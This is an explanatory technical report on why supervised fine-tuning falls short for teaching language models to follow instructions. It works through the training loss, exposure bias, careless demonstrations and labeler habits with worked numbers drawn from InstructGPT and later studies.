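# The limits of supervised fine-tuning for instruction following

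## How a language model is taught to follow instructions from written examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a language model that predicts text into one that carries out requests. People write answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to reproduce those answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with a September 2026 edition, still treats SFT as the foundation of post-training, the work a developer does on a model after its initial training on raw text.

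A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt is the text a user supplies at the start. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web.

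### Continuing a text and carrying out a request

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave two OpenAI models the same French prompt, which asked for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. One model was GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and the other was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, including one about a child curious about the games of the gods. InstructGPT began the story, describing a lost, exhausted frog looking for a way to reach the past.

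GPT-3's response followed from its training. It was trained to predict the next token on a webpage, which Ouyang and colleagues note is a different goal from following a user's instructions. On the web, a sentence that asks for a story about a frog may well appear in a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior with an English prompt. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to write similar requests about climate change and the big bang.

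A base model can answer a question, but a bare prompt leaves open what kind of document the model is continuing. The researchers chose the frog prompt to illustrate the contrast, although they did not hand-pick the outputs. When another of their prompts asked what a list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, like those in an exam, but they report that it does answer the question about half the time. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) points out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, so pretraining text already contains some requests followed by what was requested.

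Early GPT-3 users worked around this by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was the text they wanted. The InstructGPT paper has schematic examples, including two that contain no instruction. One is a list of baby names for a boy, with Alfred and Theo filled in and the third line blank. The other gives a passage, followed by a parent's explanation that he rephrased it for his second grader, and stops at the colon where the rephrased version would begin.

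OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, describes the further training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out by prompting. The small amount of computation involved fits that description. The SFT run for the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3.

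### The loss on a written answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model further on a set of demonstrations. Each demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that shows the model what to do, and the model is trained to reproduce that answer when given the prompt. Developers pay people, called labelers, to write demonstrations or to judge model answers.

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. Suppose the set contains prompts *x*ᵢ with answers *y*ᵢ, each answer *T*ᵢ tokens long. In slightly different notation, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the conventional loss as

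$$
L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1}\right)}{\sum_i T_i}
$$

where *p* with subscript θ is the probability that the model assigns under its current weights θ. For every token of every answer, one looks up the probability the model gave to that token after reading the prompt and the answer so far, takes the negative logarithm, and averages. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing. At probability 0.5 the cost is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

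*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a request to translate "The dog runs" into French. The answer in the demonstration is "Le chien court." The probabilities below are invented, and a real tokenizer might split the words differently.

| Token to predict | Text the model has before it | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | the request | 0.20 | 1.61 |
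| chien | the request, then "Le" | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| court | the request, then "Le chien" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | the request, then "Le chien court" | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end-of-answer marker | the request, then the whole sentence | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The five losses add up to 4.93, an average of 0.99 per token. A training step then shifts the weights slightly to lower this average, which tends to raise the five probabilities and lower those of the alternatives at each position. The preceding words in every row come from the demonstration, so the second row has "Le" in front of it even if the model would have opened with "Un".

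Nearly half of the loss in this example comes from the last row. The base model can translate the sentence well enough, but it predicts more text afterwards, perhaps another sentence to translate. A good part of what SFT teaches is when to stop, as a small exercise in Lambert's book shows. The exercise trains OLMo 2 1B, an open base model with about a billion parameters, on No Robots, a set of demonstrations written by people, and prints the model's output at intervals. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops. The exercise also isolates the effect of SFT better than the frog story does, because the InstructGPT model that wrote about the frog had gone through two more stages of training.

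The table has no rows for the words of the request because developers, by convention, mask prompt tokens out of the loss. They do this so that the model learns to write answers rather than imitate users. Lambert notes that the loss is otherwise the same as in pretraining. The prompt still affects every row, since each probability depends on it. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that removes the instructions from the training examples and trains the model on the answers alone. A model trained that way can learn what answers look like in general, but the examples contain nothing to connect an answer to its request.

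Masking is popular, but it is not clearly the best choice. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, gave prompt tokens a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.5, and got better results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks when the answers in the training data were short. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights on both prompt and answer in 525 training runs, covering five base models and three datasets. Conventional masking never had the best average score for any pairing of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by about 6.55 percent on average. That average probably overstates the benefit of other weights, because it compares the best of 35 settings, picked by its benchmark scores, with a single fixed one. In more than half of the fifteen pairings, the gain was under 3 percent. Masking remains a reasonable default, and this report uses the masked loss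 unless stated otherwise.

### Where the demonstrations come from

One source of demonstrations is data that researchers had already collected for other purposes. Natural language processing has hundreds of public datasets, each built for a single task such as translation or judging whether a review is favorable. Each record pairs an input with a correct output but lacks a request. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) describes the missing piece as a template, a text that states the task or joins the input to the output. Once someone has written a template for a dataset, a program can turn every record in it into a demonstration.

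Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets, which they sorted into twelve clusters of related tasks, and named the result FLAN. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for instance by asking for a movie review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. To test whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions or only to do the tasks it was trained on, they withheld a whole cluster from training, tested on that cluster, and repeated this for the other clusters. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

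In the same paper, the researchers also removed the instructions and trained the model on bare pairs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." The model did substantially worse on unseen tasks, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. These tasks ask a model to finish a sentence or paragraph, and an instruction adds little when the task is already to continue a text.

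Sanh and colleagues built T0 at about the same time. It also drew on 62 datasets under twelve tasks, but 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote its templates in response to an open call. One template turns a premise and a hypothesis into a question about whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is true, and the answer is yes, maybe or no. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from tasks it had not trained on.

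Researchers tend to build public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, so the answers are often a label or a phrase. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57 percent of their prompts when Ouyang and colleagues had labelers sort them by use. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent. Because of this mismatch, models trained on the FLAN and T0 datasets did poorly when OpenAI tested them on its customers' prompts.

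The other source is people hired to write answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that included how well they handled sensitive prompts. The contractors had to infer what the author of a prompt wanted, and skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Their answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts that contractors had written and 39 for prompts from customers.

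Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in InstructGPT's SFT training data, and customers wrote the other 1,430. The common account that labelers answered requests from real users is therefore true of only a small part of this data. OpenAI needed instructions to train the first model that could follow them, and customers seldom sent instructions to GPT-3. Labelers based some of their prompts on uses that customers had named when they applied for access. The prompts are also less varied than their number suggests, because OpenAI made several training examples out of one labeler instruction by changing the worked examples that accompanied it.

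According to Lambert, human-written sets of as few as ten thousand examples gave the best results available soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but large sets of model-written answers now work best on most tasks. The training loss function is the same for both because it has no term for who wrote an answer.

### Where the limits could come from

The InstructGPT paper used SFT as the first of three stages, fine-tuning GPT-3 on labelers' demonstrations. In the second, labelers ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings to give each answer a score. In the third, OpenAI trained the SFT model further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

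The two added stages imply that OpenAI thought SFT was not enough, but they do not show why. The demonstrations may be careless, too few or too similar, in which case better ones would be enough. The loss might teach the model the wrong lesson even from flawless demonstrations, in which case the formula needs to change. Or the problem could be the use of written answers at all. The demonstration "Le chien court." does not show whether the labeler would have preferred another correct translation, or how bad a wrong one would have been, and writing the sentence more carefully would not add that information. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the practical question for anyone training a model is how much each contributes to SFT's shortfall.

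## What the training loss rewards and what it ignores

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each possible answer the probability that a labeler would write it. The loss doesn't measure quality, so a careless answer that labelers often write gets a high probability, even if there is an excellent answer that gets zero because they never write it.

### Fitting the distribution of written answers

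Let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a labeler who reads prompt *x* writes answer *y*. Labelers differ, so *q* spreads over many answers, even though a training set usually contains only one of them per prompt. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the token losses of one answer add up to the negative logarithm of that product. Over many demonstrations, the average of this sum approaches its expected value, which splits into two terms:

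$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right]
$$

The last term is the entropy of the labelers' answers, a measure of how much they vary. It does not contain θ, so training cannot change it. The term before it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *q* to the model's distribution, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by lowering this divergence. (The loss given earlier also divides by the total number of tokens, but that number is fixed for a given training set.) Arora, El Asri and colleagues obtain the same result token by token in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022).

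Researchers call this the forward KL divergence because it averages over the answers in the data. The reverse version averages over the model's own answers. Suppose a model reproduces the labelers' distribution nine times out of ten, and the tenth time writes something that no labeler would. Its forward divergence is −ln 0.9, about 0.11 per answer, whether the tenth answer is a harmless digression or a dangerous falsehood. The reverse divergence would be infinite in both cases. The forward divergence is large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that labelers do write. SFT therefore trains a model to cover everything in the demonstrations, including the mistakes. If three labelers in ten get a date wrong, the best-fitting model gets it wrong three times in ten.

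### Equal weight for facts and synonyms

Suppose a labeler writes that the Great Fire of London, in 1666, destroyed a large part of the city. The model assigns probability 0.5 each to "1666" and "1665" for the date, and 0.5 each to "large" and "big" for the adjective. If each of these is one token, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, at both positions. The training step also raises the written token's probability and lowers the alternative's equally strongly in both cases, so it discourages "big" as much as the wrong year.

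The loss can even rank two models in the wrong order:

| | Probability of "1666" | Probability of "large" | Loss on the two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 |

Model A almost always gets the year right and varies its adjective among "large", "big", "great" and "huge". Model B gets the year wrong half the time, but its loss is slightly lower.

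Over many demonstrations, the two kinds of uncertainty become distinguishable. Labelers who know the date all write "1666", but some write "large" and others "big". The loss on the adjective therefore includes entropy that training cannot remove, while the loss on the date can fall to zero. Equal weighting would not harm a model that could match *q* exactly. Real models fall short of *q*, and nothing in the loss makes their errors fall on adjectives rather than dates.

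It is hard to measure how many tokens matter in this way. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence on a related question, how many tokens depend on distant context. In one study it cites, about 9 percent of tokens in natural text did. A model's loss on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with its performance on long-context tasks, while its loss on the other 91 percent was almost unrelated to performance. The average loss over all tokens mostly reflects that 91 percent. The tokens at issue here are not quite the same, since a wrong year can be a purely local mistake, but the study shows that an average loss may reveal little about the tokens that matter.

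The contrast between made-up facts and synonyms comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper that used human comparisons to train models to summarize Reddit posts. It gives three reasons why maximizing the likelihood of human-written text, as SFT does, differs from producing good text. The objective doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. It rewards a model for placing probability on all human demonstrations, including low-quality ones. And when the model generates, it works from text unlike what it trained on, which can make its output worse. The paper reports that labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a purely supervised model ten times as large.

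The blogger nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize*, agreed that these are real or possible defects of ordinary training but doubted that they justify reinforcement learning. Low-quality data is as much a problem for comparisons, and OpenAI took great care over the quality of its labels. Any method that trains on the model's own samples can deal with the change in the text the model works from. To correct an important error such as "Paris, the capital of Canada", a reader could mark the word "Canada", and training could lower its probability there. A judgment of the whole summary doesn't record which word was wrong, so training has to recover that information.

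Another criticism in the essay is of the comparison with supervised training. The supervised model learned from summaries by Reddit users, and labelers rated its output about as highly as those summaries. The other model learned from the preferences of the labelers who later judged it, so it would be surprising if they had not liked it more. The 61 and 43 percent therefore reflect a difference in data as well as objective, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap each accounts for. I think the objections to the loss still hold despite this criticism, but they rest more on the mathematics than on that result.

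### No examples of what to avoid

A demonstration shows the model what to answer but not which answers to avoid. At each position, training does lower the probability of every token other than the demonstrated one, but in proportion to the probability the model already gave it, regardless of whether that token is wrong or an acceptable alternative.

Yoav Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) uses an argument from learning theory to explain why this might matter. A learner who sees only demonstrations depends on the teacher's choice of examples. If the teacher, through malice or neglect, leaves out the examples that would rule out a wrong hypothesis, the learner can hold on to it indefinitely. A learner who can propose an answer and hear whether it is correct can test the hypothesis. Even a hostile teacher must then reveal the mistake, as long as the teacher's verdicts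 are truthful. Goldberg considers truthfulness a reasonable assumption for a theoretical argument, but it holds only partly in RLHF, where the verdicts during training come from a reward model that is sometimes wrong.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The training prompts always said that jacks, queens and kings count as 10, so a model could match every demonstration either by using the value in the prompt or by always using 10. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, learned to always use 10, and its accuracy on prompts that changed the value to 5 fell to near zero during training.

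Letting the model try answers under the new rule, with feedback on failures, would have revealed this. But the researchers fixed the problem without negative examples, by varying the value of the face cards across the training prompts. SFT with the same loss then did much better on values absent from the training data. Positive examples alone can exclude a wrong rule if the people choosing them know which wrong rules to expect. That is feasible for a card game, but nobody can list the wrong rules in advance for open-ended requests. Letting the model make its own mistakes is one way to find them.

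Goldberg is less persuaded by a more common complaint, that SFT penalizes valid paraphrases. It may train the model toward a phrasing that is hard to learn when the model could already produce an equally good one. He finds this intuitive but not convincing, since supervised training works very well in practice and reinforcement learning is hard to get right. The derivation above supports his doubt. Training on a single demonstration that uses "large" lowers the probability of "big", but if labelers use the two words equally often, the model with the lowest expected loss does too. The complaint is stronger when the model trains many times on a few demonstrations. Goldberg's main argument for reinforcement learning concerns answers that contain facts the model does not know.

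### Continuing from the model's own words

During SFT, the model always predicts the next word from words the labeler wrote, but when it generates a response, it has to continue from its own. If it starts with something no labeler would have written, it has to continue a text unlike any in its training, and may make further mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists it as a weakness of SFT, which gives a model no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

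Arora and colleagues bound the total error using a result from imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Let ε be the average error per token when the model continues human text, and let *T* be the length of the output in tokens. If mistakes don't affect later tokens, the total error is *T*ε. In the worst case, each mistake causes errors in all later tokens, and the total can reach *T*²ε. For a 100-token output with an error of 0.01 per token, the total is 1 in the first case and can reach 100 in the second.

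They then measured how error accumulated in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, using a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles in place of a perfect writer. Over outputs of up to 512 tokens, the accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. Total error was 39 percent above the no-accumulation baseline with ordinary sampling, and 61 percent above it when the model always chose its most probable token. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) had suggested the opposite. It gave a language model 100-token prefixes of real text, the model's own output, shuffled words or random tokens. Even after random tokens, the model returned to text with basic linguistic structure. The two findings are compatible because a model's text can become grammatical again without becoming coherent again. Both studies used small models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

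The best-known argument that a model's errors compound comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the figure approaches zero as answers get longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to about 693 steps. The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that the model never corrects itself. Arbuzov and colleagues reject both assumptions and argue that reliability depends on a small number of decisive tokens. They built their alternative formula from other people's results, and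 nobody has yet fitted it to a benchmark.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner trained only on demonstrations can avoid quadratic growth. With the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, the number of demonstrations needed for a given quality need not grow with the length of the output, provided that the total score for an output stays within a fixed range and some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse on longer tasks. The paper describes its small test on language generation as largely consistent with this, though more nuanced.

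The second condition is the doubtful one for language models. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine the case where no setting of the weights matches the expert, for instance because a small model is imitating a much stronger one. Next-token training can then settle on a model whose error is larger than that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the length of the output. They prove that every objective that adds up separate losses for each token has this problem in the worst case, so changing the loss helps only up to a point. The danger therefore arises when a model is trained to imitate token by token but cannot fully match the expert, which is also when equal weighting does harm.

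How much this matters in practice now depends heavily on the model. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors there were, the worse the models did at turn 100. This held even for models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect when the history was correct.

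Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in the context, or that they may benefit because their reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context. Removing the history also helped models that do not reason first, which fits the second explanation.

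Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested recovery within a single answer. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a school math problem, had another model insert an error, such as "15" for "1.5", and let the first model continue:

| Model | Correct without the error (%) | Correct after the error (%) |
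|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |

Llama once used an overtime rate of 1.5 that the researchers had planted, then identified the problem's actual rate as 1.2 and restarted the calculation. The result for QwQ, a reasoning model like R1, fell to 24.0 percent when another model had written the opening, so its ability to recover from errors seems to depend on a familiar style of text. The planted errors were also unlike the models' own and may have been easier to detect.

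A model's own errors can be harder for it to escape. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examined failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to solve problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue from each one 16 times. In the attempts shown in the paper, the model often reached the right answer from the early cuts, but at a later cut the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

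Exposure bias is therefore a serious problem on long tasks for models without extended reasoning, but a much smaller one for some models that have it. None of these experiments isolates the effect of SFT, because developers had usually trained the models by several methods. Researchers who compare training on fixed outputs with training on a model's own outputs tend to favor the latter, and *DistillLens* (2026) notes that it gives better results but takes longer. InstructGPT's demonstrations were so short that errors had few chances to build up, so the equal weighting of tokens probably mattered more.

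### A worse loss with better answers

Developers often track the validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. When it starts to rise, the model is fitting peculiarities of the training answers, and developers usually stop training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models reached this point after one epoch (one pass through the demonstrations). They trained for 16 epochs, and training beyond the first still improved both the reward model's scores and human preference ratings. They therefore chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, and chose among versions of their FLAN and T0 baselines in the same way.

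The paper does not explain how answers can improve while the loss gets worse, but the synonym example suggests one way. Suppose that labelers use "large" and "big" equally often, and that extra training moves the model from an even split to 0.95 for "large" and 0.05 for "big". Its average loss on this word in new demonstrations rises from 0.69 to 1.52, because the loss is 3.0 whenever a labeler wrote "big", but readers would not mind the change. If the same training also concentrates probability where that helps, such as on carrying out the request instead of drifting from it, people will prefer the result. The validation loss also would not reflect any improvement in how the model continues from its own words, since it is always calculated on human prefixes.

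The validation loss is still useful, but past a certain point a lower loss no longer identifies the better model, so a developer needs another measure to decide when to stop training. The reward model's score is not a neutral measure, because the reward model was trained on comparisons by the same labelers, but the human ratings agreed with it. This affects how to read InstructGPT's results, because OpenAI used the score to choose which version of the SFT model to keep as the baseline. That baseline therefore depended on comparisons as well as demonstrations.

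## Demonstrations of uneven quality

Suppose a developer collects 100 answers to similar prompts. Seventy are careful and thirty are careless, and nothing in the prompts tells them apart. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes a careful answer. The part of the average loss that depends on *p* is

$$
L(p) = -0.7\,\ln p \;-\; 0.3\,\ln(1-p)
$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where 0.7/*p* equals 0.3/(1 − *p*), so the best-fitting model writes a careless answer 30 percent of the time. The losses below are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

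| How often the model is careful | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1.39 |
| 100% | infinite |

Users would much prefer a model that is careful 99 percent of the time, but when 30 of every 100 demonstrations are careless, its loss is twice that of a model that is careful half the time. Its loss is 4.6 nats on each careless demonstration and close to zero on each careful one. Further training on the same data would push it back toward being careful 70 percent of the time.

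More answers from the same labelers would not help, because the best-fitting model depends only on the proportion of careless answers. Removing careless answers does help, even if the reviewer makes mistakes. If a reviewer discards 20 of the 30 careless answers and accidentally discards 10 of the 70 careful ones, 60 careful and 10 careless answers remain. The best-fitting model is then careless 14 percent of the time, about half the original rate, though the dataset is 30 percent smaller.

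### When a model is more careful than its data

The calculation gives the probabilities a model learns, but users read text that a program picks using those probabilities. If the program always picks the most probable token, and the first token determines whether an answer is careful, the model in the example gives a careful answer every time. Developers can also lower the temperature, a sampling setting, to exaggerate the differences between probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16.

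Always choosing the most probable wording favors common phrases, which may or may not be good. Suppose careful answers have ten different openings, each with a probability of 7 percent, while careless answers all begin with the same stock phrase, which has a probability of 30 percent. The program then picks the stock phrase every time because it is the most probable opening.

Tasks with a single correct answer avoid this difficulty, since all the careful labelers write the same thing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment on such a task, deciding whether a review is positive or negative. The researchers reversed a share of the training labels and measured the accuracy of three fine-tuned models:

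| Model | All labels correct (%) | 20% of labels reversed (%) | 40% of labels reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

Accuracy fell by less than four points when a fifth of the labels were wrong. A model that gave wrong answers in proportion to the wrong labels would have lost far more, so the models mostly followed the correct majority. When 40 percent of the labels were wrong, that majority was slim, and two of the models did much worse.

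Harm was more noticeable in a task where the model had to extract an answer from a passage. When the researchers replaced 20 percent of the training answers with answers to other questions, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 85.7 to 79.0. Scores were erratic at higher replacement rates (52.2 at 30 percent and 73.9 at 40 percent), so no single figure deserves much weight. But overall, wrong answers did the most damage, while typos and bad grammar in the prompts did little. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) suggests that training on garbled instructions may help a model cope with garbled requests. A developer with limited time for cleaning data should probably spend it on the answers.

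These experiments may understate the harm from real carelessness. Answers to other questions are wrong at random, so they contain no pattern for a model to learn. But careless people tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, such as skipping the second half of a request, and a model can learn to do the same. The 2026 paper cites earlier work in which BERT, a Google language model from 2018, handled artificial label errors well but performed substantially worse when the errors were realistic.

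A model can also end up more careful than its data if training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Pretraining leaves a base model with some tendency to answer carefully. If it starts out answering carefully 95 percent of the time, SFT on the 100 answers pulls that rate toward 70 percent, but a short run might leave it at 85. This is less likely to have helped InstructGPT, which went through its demonstrations 16 times. Pretraining can also make a model less careful, because the web has plenty of careless text.

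Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, a stronger view of what pretraining contributes. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when answering users. If that is right, fine-tuning on thirty careless answers does not make a model forget how to be careful, but it can still make the model less likely to be careful.

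### Why labelers' answers differ

Labelers differ in skill and effort, and OpenAI tried to screen for skill when hiring for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text, rank model answers, and write answers to a small set of sensitive prompts. The researchers graded the written answers from 1 to 7. The soft cutoffs were 75 percent agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average grade of 6 on the written answers, but the final selection was subjective.

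A candidate could average 6 on the writing test and still give some weak answers. The test covered sensitive prompts, but only 0.9 percent of the prompts in the SFT training data were labeled as having sensitive content, so the scores were little evidence of how well a candidate would summarize an article or write a story. Effort is harder to screen for, and some of the 19 labelers who answered a survey found the work repetitive, although others thought it had enough variety.

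Even diligent labelers produce uneven data if the guidelines change. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent. It told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asks for a confident answer to a question that has none, a labeler might offer a best guess under the first rule and explain the uncertainty under the second. A model trained on answers from before and after a change like this learns to guess in some cases and explain the uncertainty in others. Competent labelers can also disagree under identical guidelines, and better screening would not solve that.

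Some of InstructGPT's demonstrations are so short that they might look like low-effort work. Answers to prompts written by labelers averaged 38 tokens, and a quarter of them had at most 9. Answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens.

However, labelers' prompts were longer than customers', averaging 437 tokens compared with 153. OpenAI had asked for some labeler prompts to contain an instruction and several worked examples, and a long prompt of this kind may need only a short answer. For example, if a prompt lists five reviews, each marked positive or negative, and then gives a sixth, the complete answer is one word. The mix of tasks therefore explains the gap in answer length better than the quality of the work does. Detecting low effort would require comparing different labelers' answers to the same prompts.

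### Learning the writer along with the task

Labelers also have habits of phrasing and topic, which can reveal who wrote a prompt. The 70/30 calculation then no longer applies, because the model can learn a separate rate of carelessness for each writer. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether models pick up such habits. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowd workers. In one of them, OpenBookQA, a single worker had written 24 percent of the 5,457 science questions.

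Adding to each OpenBookQA question the ID of the worker who wrote it raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent, so knowing the writer helped the model answer. In a separate test, a BERT model trained to identify the writer from the text alone recognized the most prolific OpenBookQA worker with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications.

They then trained the model on some workers' questions and tested it on other workers' questions. For all five groups of unseen workers in OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. To check whether the unseen workers had just written harder questions, the researchers took the most prolific workers in each dataset, held out one worker's questions at a time, and then moved 10 to 30 percent of them into the training set. Accuracy on the remainder rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points,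 in OpenBookQA and in a second question set, CommonsenseQA. Difficulty alone would not explain this gain, since the remaining questions had not become easier.

The effect was weak in the third dataset, MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 workers. A larger dataset with the work divided more evenly among workers seems to offer some protection. InstructGPT's demonstrations were more like OpenBookQA, because a small team wrote most of the prompts and reusing single instructions repeated individual habits. A model trained on such data might answer carelessly when a user writes like a careless labeler. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on examples from people who wrote none of the training data, which would expose the problem.

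A developer who knows who wrote each answer can also use that knowledge to reduce the damage. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained models on questions with *K* possible answers and estimated each labeler's expertise at the same time. They assumed that labeler *i* gives the answer *y* to a question *x* with probability

$$
P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}
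$$

Here βᵢ is the expertise of labeler *i*. When βᵢ is 1, the labeler's answers follow the distribution that the model is meant to learn, and when it is 0, the labeler guesses at random. Training adjusts the expertise values along with the model's weights, without needing the correct answers. The method works because reliable labelers' answers fit a common pattern that random guesses do not.

The formula reduces the influence of labels from people with low expertise. Compared with ordinary SFT, it multiplies the effect of each label on the model's weights by

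$$
\frac{\beta_i\, p_\theta}{\beta_i\, p_\theta + (1-\beta_i)/K}
$$

Suppose a labeler picks one of four options, and the model gives that option a probability of only 0.05. If the labeler's expertise is 0.9, the factor is 0.64, and the label still changes the model a good deal. If the expertise is 0.1, the factor is 0.02, and the label has almost no effect.

On three datasets with real labels from workers of mixed reliability, the method beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. Ghiasvand and colleagues built the worker pools from the most and least reliable people in each dataset, so an ordinary pool would probably show a smaller gain. On five sets of multiple-choice questions with simulated errors, the method beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average.

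The largest model had only 780 million parameters, but the fixed list of options is a more serious limitation for instruction following. The formula has no obvious counterpart for essays, because a careless essay is not a random pick from *K* possible essays. For open-ended answers, developers have mostly relied on choosing better writers and discarding bad work.

### Screening and filtering in Llama 2

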